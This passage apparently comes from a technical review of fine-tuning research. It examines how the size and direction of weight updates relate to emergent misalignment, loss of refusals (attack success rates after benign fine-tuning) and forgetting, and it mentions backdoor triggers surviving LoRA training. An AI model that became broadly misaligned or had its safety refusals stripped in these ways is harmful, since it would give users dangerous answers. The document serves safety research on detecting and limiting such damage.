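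For each of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found the last checkpoint at which the two versions did not differ significantly. These checkpoints came between steps 8 and 36 of 40, when the models had learned 75% to 100% of the insecure-coding skill (93% on average). In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the skill had reached 93.3% by step 8, and alignment deteriorated sharply afterwards. Stopping at these checkpoints would have kept at least 90% of the skill in five of the seven runs. Some of the checkpoints may already have been slightly misaligned, though, because a real difference may not be statistically significant.

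OpenAI doesn't give customers intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead. This shrank the gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions from 2.38 points to 0.56, a 76.5% reduction in misalignment, while keeping 97.7% of task performance.

Schreiber and Goldstein did not measure update norms in these experiments. A lower learning rate and an earlier checkpoint both normally give a smaller update, so the results fit the idea that larger updates cause more misalignment. If the GPT-4o update shrank in proportion to the learning rate, it became about 33 times smaller, yet the model kept nearly all of the skill and about a quarter of the misalignment. The norm would then have fallen by a much larger factor than either the skill or the misalignment. Testing this would require the weights, which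 OpenAI doesn't release.

The coding results seem to conflict with Soligo and colleagues' finding that the general solution is easier to reach, since broad misalignment came last. But their narrow and general solutions came from medical data, and Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiments gave a different result from their coding ones. All 12 open models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment came, on average, after only 38.6% of the fall in training loss, and in no run could stopping early keep 90% of that fall and avoid misalignment. The coding figures measure progress with a test of the skill and the medical ones use loss, but the gap between them is large. Reckless medical advice is also much closer in content to a test about harm and safety, so some of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour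 itself.

### The Overlap Score

If direction matters so much, a better weight measure might count only movement in directions that affect safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, proposed such a measure, the Overlap Score:

OS = (P vec(ΔW))′ F (P vec(ΔW))

Here vec(ΔW) is the update flattened into one vector, and P is a random projection that compresses it to 4,096 numbers. F is the Fisher matrix, compressed the same way, which Springer and colleagues estimated from the model's gradients on 100 safe answers. The score is high when the update is large in directions that strongly affect the probability of those answers. A company hosting adapters could calculate F once for each base model, then score each adapter without running it.

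The score depends on both size and direction. A fair test would compare it with the squared norm alone to see how much the directions add, but Springer and colleagues did not report that comparison.

The compression may also make the score behave more like a norm than expected from its formula. Projecting two vectors onto 4,096 random directions typically changes the cosine between them by about 1/64, or 0.016. If the true cosine between an update and the safety gradients is much smaller than this, most of the score is noise, and the average size of that noise is proportional to the update's squared norm.

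Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Alpaca Top 100 is a set of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Pure Bad contains 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. A judge scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

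| Training data | LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA, Llama-3.2-3B | Full, Qwen3-1.7B | Full, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (summaries) | 2.07 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.68 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.63 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.15 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
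| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Pure Bad | 4.55 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.51 |

With full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was high for Pure Bad and for the financial and medical advice, and substantially lower for the first three datasets. It did not clearly separate Alpaca Top 100 from the harmless datasets, even though training on Alpaca Top 100 raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the projection or the variety of the Alpaca examples may be responsible.

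Even without this exception, the results would show that the score separates two groups of datasets, but not that it predicts the amount of harm. Full fine-tuning on GSM8K gave Qwen a harmfulness rating of 3.42, compared with 3.86 for bad medical advice, a fairly small gap for datasets in different groups. GSM8K also caused far more harm than SamSum, which is in the same group.

The score did not clearly track harmfulness for LoRA adapters. The harmfulness of the Llama adapters ranged from 1.10 to 4.89, so a lack of variation can't explain this. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces strong new directions into the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix calculated before training less reliable.

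In their theory, an update can start out perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety and then bend towards them because of the curvature of the training loss, which is another reason to doubt a fixed Fisher matrix. They derive a lower bound on safety loss that grows with the fourth power of training time t. Since the norm grows roughly in proportion to t at first, a small increase in norm could then do much more damage late in training than early on. The bending may well happen, but the proof doesn't establish the fourth-power law, because the bound also subtracts an error of order t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (at t = 0.1, they are 0.001 and 0.0001), so the bound can fall below zero and guarantee nothing.

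A direction can also matter in the hidden states without the weights moving along it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a misalignment direction during training. Removing it from the hidden states reduced broad misalignment to zero, but removing it from the updates to the matrices that write to the hidden state left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in a control run. A measure of only the weight updates along this direction would have missed the remaining misalignment.

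### Safety loss without conflicting gradients

Overlap with safety directions can also mean that the training examples themselves pull the model away from safety, which is called gradient conflict. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety loss depends on gradient conflict. The study used harmless training data, so its results concern the loss of refusals, not emergent misalignment.

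They used full fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or for having the least conflict by one of two gradient-based methods. They also tested two versions of the model with extra safety training, on 256 and 10,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 6.2% for the standard model and zero for the other two. Afterwards it was much higher in every case:

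| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing examples with little conflict lowered the ASR in five of the six comparisons and raised it in the sixth. Conflict therefore affects how much safety a model loses, but a model can lose most of its safety without conflict, so screening the training data for conflicting examples would not have prevented the damage.

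This doesn't refute the Overlap Score, which measures the finished update rather than the training examples. Data with little conflict could still produce an update that moves the weights in sensitive directions. But Guo and colleagues also found that those directions become more sensitive during training. In one of the final layer's matrices, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals rose 11.2-fold after training on 100 examples. A score based on the original Fisher matrix would miss that change.

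After fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, LoRA preserved safety much better than full fine-tuning. Across the three starting models, attack success rates were 2.4% to 24.5% with LoRA and 59.6% to 85.7% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA rates had risen to between 31.2% and 58.8%. Guo and colleagues attribute the early protection partly to LoRA's smaller weight changes, but the two methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of norm.

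Ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to zero after the 100-example training. If such a brief repair barely moves the weights, the repaired and unsafe models are about equally far from the starting point, so the norm of the total change would hardly distinguish them. Such quick recoveries may not always be genuine, though. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few aligned examples seemed to realign an emergently misaligned model almost at once, but that differences in the length of the training answers explained most of the effect.

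Guo and colleagues also reduced the ASR without further training, by starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". For the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, this cut the ASR after fine-tuning from 59.6% to 2.1%. The weights were the same in both tests, so every norm, rank and overlap score was the same.

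## Update strength measured against the pretrained spectrum

Norm, stable rank and effective rank describe an adapter's update but not the pretrained matrix it changes. An update with a spectral norm of 5 could dominate a matrix whose largest singular value is 2 and barely affect one whose largest is 50. Comparing an update with the pretrained matrix requires reading the base model's weights but not running the model.

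### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues took the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each fine-tuned matrix, W + ΔW, and computed the cosine similarity of each vector with every singular vector of the pretrained matrix, W. They call a vector an intruder dimension if its highest similarity is below a cutoff such as 0.5.

An intruder can still be a mixture of pretrained directions. An equal mixture of five perpendicular pretrained directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each, so it counts as an intruder at a cutoff of 0.5. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of 4,096 such directions has a similarity of only 0.016 with each.

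In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, and full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the top ten singular vectors. However, when Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the top ten in models trained on code, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruder dimensions.

The number of intruder dimensions correlated strongly with forgetting across RoBERTa training runs at several learning rates (Spearman correlation 0.971), and less strongly in LLaMA2-7B (0.59). The published p-values are consistent with 15 checkpoints for RoBERTa and 30 for LLaMA2-7B. Higher learning rates and longer training increased both intruder dimensions and forgetting, so these correlations can't show that one causes the other.

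To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to a fraction λ of its size:

W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuv′

Here σ is the intruder's singular value, and u and v are its singular vectors. These are some of the results, as percentage changes relative to the unaltered fine-tuned model:

| Model and training data | LoRA rank | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
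|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 256 | 0.3 | −4.3% | −12.8% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |

Moderately shrinking an intruder dimension often reduced forgetting substantially while barely lowering performance on the new task. New-task performance could also suffer if the dimension was shrunk drastically, especially at low ranks, where a single direction holds more of what the adapter has learned.

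The control experiment shrank a neighbouring pretrained direction with a similar singular value, and forgetting increased. This control is weaker than it looks, because shrinking an intruder undoes part of the update and moves the weights back towards the base model, while shrinking a pretrained direction moves them further away. A fairer control would shrink some other part of the update by the same norm.

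Counting intruders also ignores their strength. *VeFA* (2025) found that a layer could have a moderate number of intruders that carried a lot of the update's energy, or the reverse.

### A critical strength for each matrix

Shuttleworth and colleagues proposed, as a rough condition, that a random direction should become an intruder if its strength exceeds the largest singular value of W. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a more exact condition from the whole pretrained spectrum.

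The derivation is simplest for a square matrix W with singular values σ₁ to σₚ. Add an update θuv′, where u and v have length 1, so that θ is the update's only nonzero singular value. A number z that isn't already a singular value of W becomes one after the update exactly when

(X(z) − 1/θ)² = Φᵤ(z)Φᵥ(z)

with

Φᵤ(z) = Σ (u·uᵢ)² z/(z² − σᵢ²)

X(z) = Σ (u·uᵢ)(v·vᵢ) σᵢ/(z² − σᵢ²)

The vectors uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular vectors of W, and Φᵥ has the same formula as Φᵤ with v and vᵢ in place of u and uᵢ. All three sums depend on how the update lines up with the pretrained directions.

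Xie and Alanwar then assume that u and v point in random directions. In that case (u·uᵢ)² is about 1/p for every i. The products in X are positive as often as negative, so X is about zero. Both Φᵤ and Φᵥ become

φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and the condition reduces to θ = 1/φ(z). Above the largest pretrained singular value, φ falls as z rises, so a stronger update produces a larger new singular value. To stand out above the whole pretrained spectrum, the update has to exceed the critical strength

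θ_c = 1/φ(z₀)

where z₀ is a point just above σ₁. Matrices that aren't square need one more term.

An adapter's strength is its scaling factor times the largest singular value of BA, which is the spectral norm of ΔW. Dividing the critical strength by it gives the threshold, the number by which someone would have to multiply the adapter to produce an intruder:

s* = θ_c / (scaling factor × σ₁(BA))

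For example, if the critical strength is 6, the scaling factor is 2 and the largest singular value of BA is 1.5, then s* is 2. The adapter as trained should have no intruder in this matrix, but doubling its update should create one.

The critical strength can be well below σ₁. For example, if the pretrained singular values are densely and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and z₀ is 1% above the largest, the critical strength is 0.38, compared with 1 under the rough condition.

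However, the result depends on the choice of z₀. When z₀ equals σ₁, φ is infinite and the critical strength is zero. In the same example, moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ raises the critical strength from 0.20 to 0.47. Over the same range of z₀ in real models, Xie and Alanwar found that the critical strength typically varied by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of their base models and 3.4 to 4.3 in the other two.

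The formula also uses only one number from the adapter, its spectral norm. Two adapters that change the same pretrained matrix have the same critical strength, so measuring them against it gives the same ranking as their spectral norms alone. The pretrained spectrum adds information only in comparisons across different matrices or base models.

### Predicted and measured thresholds

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters with ranks of 16 and 256, for seven base models. To find the actual threshold in each matrix, they scaled the adapter by 25 factors spanning a hundredfold range and recorded the first at which one of the top ten singular vectors was an intruder. The predictions were within a factor of two for 82% of the 9,840 measured thresholds, and the average Spearman correlation between predicted and measured thresholds within an adapter was 0.66. Both figures exceeded the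 targets they had set beforehand, 70% and 0.60.

Predicting a threshold to within a factor of two is fairly easy, because the thresholds within an adapter are similar. Assigning every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold would have succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the new formula, although that guess isn't a usable prediction because it requires the measurements. The rough condition of Shuttleworth and colleagues succeeded 71% of the time but ranked the matrices slightly better than the new formula did, with a correlation of 0.72.

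The formula did worst on matrices with a few singular values far above the rest. Leaving out those outliers raised the average correlation to 0.90 but made the predicted thresholds too low. The geometric mean of the two versions' predictions came within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing the results on their own adapters. On six adapters by other developers, which they had not used to make the choice, it succeeded 99.7% of the time. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than the 82%, especially because those adapters were trained with various unknown recipes.

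Real intruders usually appeared at about 0.67 to 0.83 times the strength predicted by the original formula. This is partly because trained updates don't point in random directions, and partly because an adapter has many singular values, any of which can produce the first intruder. Correcting for both raised the typical ratio of measured to predicted threshold from 0.80 to 0.95.

### The start of forgetting

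To relate the thresholds to behaviour, Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, at several strengths of the same adapter:

| Adapter | Median measured threshold | Half strength | As trained | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, rank 256 | 1.74 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

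The start of forgetting was defined as the first strength at which perplexity exceeded 1.5 times the base model's. Across 16 adapters, this strength had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the median measured threshold and was typically 1.4 times as large.

Some of this correlation would arise even if the pretrained spectrum were irrelevant. If one adapter is exactly twice as large as another in every matrix, it will reach any given perplexity at half the multiplier, and its thresholds will also be half as high. Xie and Alanwar don't report how well the reciprocal of the adapter's norm predicted the start of forgetting, so it's unclear how much the pretrained spectrum contributed.

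Results varied more in a second batch of 59 adapters. Forgetting began at 0.28 to 2.97 times the median threshold, and at half the threshold or lower in eight cases. With Mistral adapters trained at the two lowest learning rates, perplexity had passed the limit at 0.65 times the median threshold, so a model can forget before most of its matrices have intruders.

The correlation of 0.86 also uses measured thresholds, which are slow to obtain. According to Xie and Alanwar, scanning an adapter takes minutes per matrix on one GPU. At one minute each, the 224 matrices of a Mistral adapter would take nearly four hours, probably longer than measuring perplexity directly. Predicted thresholds take much less compute, because one SVD of each pretrained matrix can be reused for every adapter for that model.

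These results concern the loss of general language ability. Xie and Alanwar used perplexity and HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, but they didn't test refusals or harmful answers. Low forgetting isn't always good for safety. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, a 2026 paper on backdoors, points out that hidden triggers often survive later LoRA training on an ordinary task, whereas full fine-tuning removes more of them.

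### Comparisons at equal norm

If crossing the threshold matters more than the size of the update, updates of equal norm should do more damage in matrices above the threshold. Xie and Alanwar tested this by applying an adapter either only to the matrices predicted to be above their thresholds or only to the rest, with the same total Frobenius norm in both cases. With the rank-256 Mistral adapter at double strength, updating the above-threshold matrices raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while updating the others raised it to 39.

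The 240-fold ratio between these perplexities exaggerates the difference, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which rose by 7.6 in one case and 2.1 in the other. The groups also differed greatly in size. Mistral-7B has seven adapted matrices in each of its 32 blocks, and of these 224, 221 were above the threshold and only three were below. To match the other group's total norm, each of those three would need an update about 8.6 times as large as that group's average, enough to push it far past its own threshold.

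Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that the matching pushes some matrices past their thresholds, so they treat the ratio as a lower bound. But the experiment also compares damage spread across nearly the whole model with damage confined to three matrices. Those three matrices might matter less to the model's predictions, or later layers might compensate for the damage.

A more balanced test on Qwen, at four times the trained strength, had 143 matrices above the threshold and 53 below. Perplexity rose by 4.20 for the upper group and 2.69 for the lower, a ratio of 1.56. On Llama the ratio was about 1.5. Position relative to the threshold therefore mattered, but in Qwen the same norm in the lower group still raised perplexity by almost two-thirds as much.

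Xie and Alanwar also built five artificial updates for each of about 24 Qwen matrices to separate the shape of an update from its position. Every update had a Frobenius norm of twice the critical strength, so one with a single random direction should produce an intruder when multiplied by 0.5.

| Shape | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Random | Intruders in every matrix, typically at 0.50 |
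| Concentrated | Along the strongest pretrained directions | No intruders |
| Spread out | Along the strongest pretrained directions | No intruders |
| Concentrated | Along weaker pretrained directions | A new outlying singular value at about 0.50, but no intruder |
| Spread over 16 directions | Random | Intruders at about three times the strength |

An update along an existing direction can't create an intruder because it changes only that direction's strength. For instance, strengthening the 500th pretrained direction until it becomes the largest reorders the singular vectors but adds no new ones.

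Stable rank matters when comparing the two random updates. At the same Frobenius norm, the update with stable rank 16 has a quarter of the spectral norm of the update with stable rank 1, so a simple calculation would put its Frobenius-norm threshold for producing an intruder four times higher. The measured threshold was three times higher, because an intruder appears as soon as any one of the 16 directions is large enough.

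Neither Frobenius norm nor stable rank is enough to predict intruders, because the first two updates in the table have the same norm and concentration. However, Xie and Alanwar recorded only whether intruders formed in these tests, not how much the model forgot. An update can do harm without forming an intruder. For example, cancelling a matrix's strongest pretrained direction would leave no intruder but could ruin the model.

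### Why full fine-tuning produces few intruders

Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. The updates had participation ratios of about 385 for Qwen and 345 for Llama. Their largest singular values were typically only 0.005 and 0.008 of the critical strength, and all 420 matrices were below the threshold. Only 0.5% of the Qwen matrices and none of the Llama matrices had intruders.

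Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference from LoRA to spreading, and say the two kinds of update have comparable total energy. Their figures suggest that size also played a part. For the same Frobenius norm, an update spread evenly over 385 directions has a largest singular value √385, or about 20, times smaller than an update in one direction. So if the largest singular value is 0.005 of the critical strength, the Frobenius norm is at most about 0.1 of the critical strength.

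Qwen's rank-16 instruction adapter had a median measured threshold of 3.8, so its largest singular value was about a fifth to a quarter of the critical strength. The full update therefore seems to have been smaller as well as more spread out. The comparison is rough because Xie and Alanwar measured the full update's largest singular value after removing its overlap with the strongest pretrained directions, and that overlap might contain much of the update's norm.

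### Reducing the size of the update

If individual thresholds matter, limiting the update separately in each matrix should reduce forgetting more efficiently than shrinking all the updates equally. Xie and Alanwar tried this on the rank-256 Mistral adapter, which produced intruders in 91% of its matrices. They lowered α wherever the largest singular value would have exceeded 0.7 times the critical strength. They estimated that singular value from an earlier training run.

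| Mistral-7B | Rise in WikiText-2 perplexity | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 62.6% | Not reported |
| Standard adapter | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| Separate limit for each matrix | 1.77 | 57.8% to 58.5% | 66.0% to 68.4% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |

The ranges in the third row cover several versions with α set from the thresholds. One version reduced α equally in every matrix to match the average strength under the separate limits for each matrix. The separate limits gave 16% better perplexity but no clear difference in accuracy. Knowing which matrices exceeded their thresholds therefore added little once the overall size was right.

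Halving the learning rate, without any limits, reduced forgetting even further. It also cut the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%, which is compatible with the threshold account. But a developer could have obtained the benefit just by training a smaller update. The thresholds may still help to choose the size of the update in advance, although the constant from the earlier run may not transfer between model families.

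Qwen is a useful comparison because its adapter was below half the typical threshold. Halving its learning rate reduced the rise in perplexity from 0.35 to 0.14, a 60% fall, compared with 76% for Mistral. The absolute reduction was too small to matter in practice, as Xie and Alanwar had expected, but forgetting evidently depended on the size of the update even well below the threshold. Increasing α in the Qwen matrices to bring them closer to their thresholds raised forgetting from 0.35 to 0.99.

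In Mistral adapters of rank 256, the learning rate had an enormous effect on intruders:

| Learning rate | Matrices with intruders |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0004 | 93% |
| 0.0008 | 100% |

Rank had a smaller effect. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the share rose from 49% at rank 8 to 66% at rank 64 and 91% at rank 256. Switching the rank-64 adapter to rsLoRA, which increased its scaling factor eightfold, raised the share from 66% to 96%.

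This seems to contradict Shuttleworth and colleagues, who found fewer intruders at high ranks. But their RoBERTa experiments set α to twice the rank and kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the learning rate fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.000019 at rank 64. They also found that lower learning rates produce fewer intruders, so the decline at high ranks may be due more to the learning rate than to rank. Xie and Alanwar kept the learning rate fixed, and the largest singular value grew with rank.

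*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) likewise reports that an adapter's singular values grew during fine-tuning as performance on the pretraining task got worse. Singular values and performance both change with the number of training steps, so this is weaker evidence for the effect of size than Xie and Alanwar's results from changing α and the learning rate.

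### Random updates and trained ones

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026) added random matrices of ranks 4 to 256 to Qwen3-0.6B and measured the loss on a general dataset. Because the updates were random, the results show the effect of size without any influence from training. The loss went through a sharp transition as the Frobenius norm of the update grew, and the rank made no visible difference.

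They explain this with a simplified transformer in which every layer has the same attention head. If the model has L layers, each contributes 1/L of its update to the final result. Independent random contributions partly cancel, so their sum grows with √L instead of L. The total effect is proportional to the size of each update divided by √L, so it vanishes in a very deep model unless the updates grow at least as fast as √L.

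This transition describes how update size must scale with depth, so it doesn't give a critical norm for any particular model. Koubbi and colleagues also measure forgetting by how far the model's internal representations move, which they use as a stand-in for lost performance.

Rank did affect forgetting in trained adapters. Koubbi and colleagues suggest that training favours directions to which the model is especially sensitive, so adapters with the same norm can cause different amounts of forgetting. They measured how much of each pretrained value matrix's strongest input direction lay in the span of the directions the adapter used. The overlap was consistently higher than for random directions, and it grew during training at ranks 8 and 32.

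This is compatible with intruders, which have little similarity to any pretrained direction, because the overlap can be well above the random level and still be tiny. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random rank-8 update contains on average 0.8% of the squared length of any given direction. Double that is only 1.6%, which leaves plenty of room for new directions.

The effect of an update also built up with depth. Koubbi and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the fine-tuned model's hidden states differed from the base model's by more than 20%. During training, this layer moved earlier, on average from about layer 28 to layer 16.

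### Overlap with dominant pretrained directions

Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, start from the idea that a model's essential knowledge lies in the strongest singular directions of its weights. They measure how much of an update falls within the top k output directions:

ρₖ = ‖QₖΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

Here Qₖ projects onto those k directions, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score ranges from 0, when the update has no overlap with these directions, to 1, when it lies entirely within them. A random update to a matrix with 4,096 outputs has an expected ρ₁₂₈ of about 0.03.

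The training method removes the overlap by projecting the update away from the top k directions on both the input and output sides. This leaves the top k singular values and vectors of W unchanged. Projecting only on the output side would not preserve them, because the update could still act on the top k input directions.

Xiong and Xie report that models trained with lower-overlap methods kept more of their earlier abilities. After mathematics training, LLaMA-2 7B averaged 51.7% on three commonsense tests with their method (k = 128) and 49.6% with ordinary LoRA. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 61.8% and 61.0%, respectively. These gains are modest, given that the method removed nearly all the overlap with 128 directions.

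PiSSA had the highest overlap and the worst retention, but the experiments used the same learning rate for every method. Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's, so much of its forgetting may have come from a learning rate that was too high. The overlap comparison also covered only six methods and one matrix, the query matrix in the first layer.

Like stable rank, ρₖ doesn't change when the adapter is rescaled. It also seems to conflict with the theory of intruders. Xiong and Xie treat overlap with the strongest pretrained directions as the main danger, but in Xie and Alanwar's artificial tests, updates along those directions produced no intruders.

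The two measures concern different kinds of damage. Suppose a matrix's two largest singular values are 10 and 5, and an update of strength 12 adds a random direction perpendicular to both. The projection fully preserves the original two directions, but the new one becomes the strongest and may well be an intruder. An update that instead reduces the singular value of 10 to 1 gives complete overlap and no intruder. So a low score on either measure doesn't rule out a large change in behaviour.

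### Spreading the update during training

A more even spectrum should help if concentrated updates are the problem. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, tested this by rewarding a high participation ratio during training. They trained rank-896 adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, translation and Hausa instructions, and measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text. The last column is the share of the fine-tuned matrix's singular values that belongs to directions without a close pretrained match:

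| Training | Effective rank | Perplexity on training mixture | Wikipedia perplexity | Share without a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 361 | 4.77 | 19.6 | 0.960 |
| Reward weight 0.01 | 668 | 4.38 | 15.3 | 0.972 |
| Reward weight 0.1 | 888 | 4.53 | 14.6 | 0.973 |

Adapters that were more spread out learned the new tasks better and forgot less, even though they had slightly more weight in new directions. New directions alone therefore can't explain forgetting.

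This doesn't directly contradict Xie and Alanwar, because Sawada and Goyal count a direction as unmatched if its highest similarity to a pretrained one is below 0.9 instead of 0.5, and they include every singular vector instead of the top ten. A direction with a similarity of 0.85 counts as unmatched here, though it is well above the usual cutoff for intruders. By this measure, even full fine-tuning had an unmatched share of 0.940.

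The relation between effective rank and forgetting also changed sign depending on the comparison, so effective rank alone couldn't show which adapter had forgotten more. In ordinary LoRA, raising the configured rank from 4 to 512 increased effective rank, and Wikipedia perplexity rose from 13.6 to 15.5. At rank 512, adding the reward increased effective rank further but lowered perplexity by about one point.

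The optimiser can also reverse the effect of configured rank on forgetting. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), forgetting rose steadily with rank under Adam at a fixed learning rate. Under Muon, which makes the singular values more equal, forgetting fell at first as rank increased.

Sawada and Goyal's results still don't isolate the benefit of spreading. They also trained an adapter with a limit on its spectral norm and no reward for spread. It reached a Wikipedia perplexity of 15.7, close to the 15.3 obtained with the smaller reward, and its effective rank rose to 583. They acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of a higher effective rank from the effect of controlling the norm. Doing so would require comparing adapters that have the same spectral norm and perform equally well on the new tasks but differ in effective rank.
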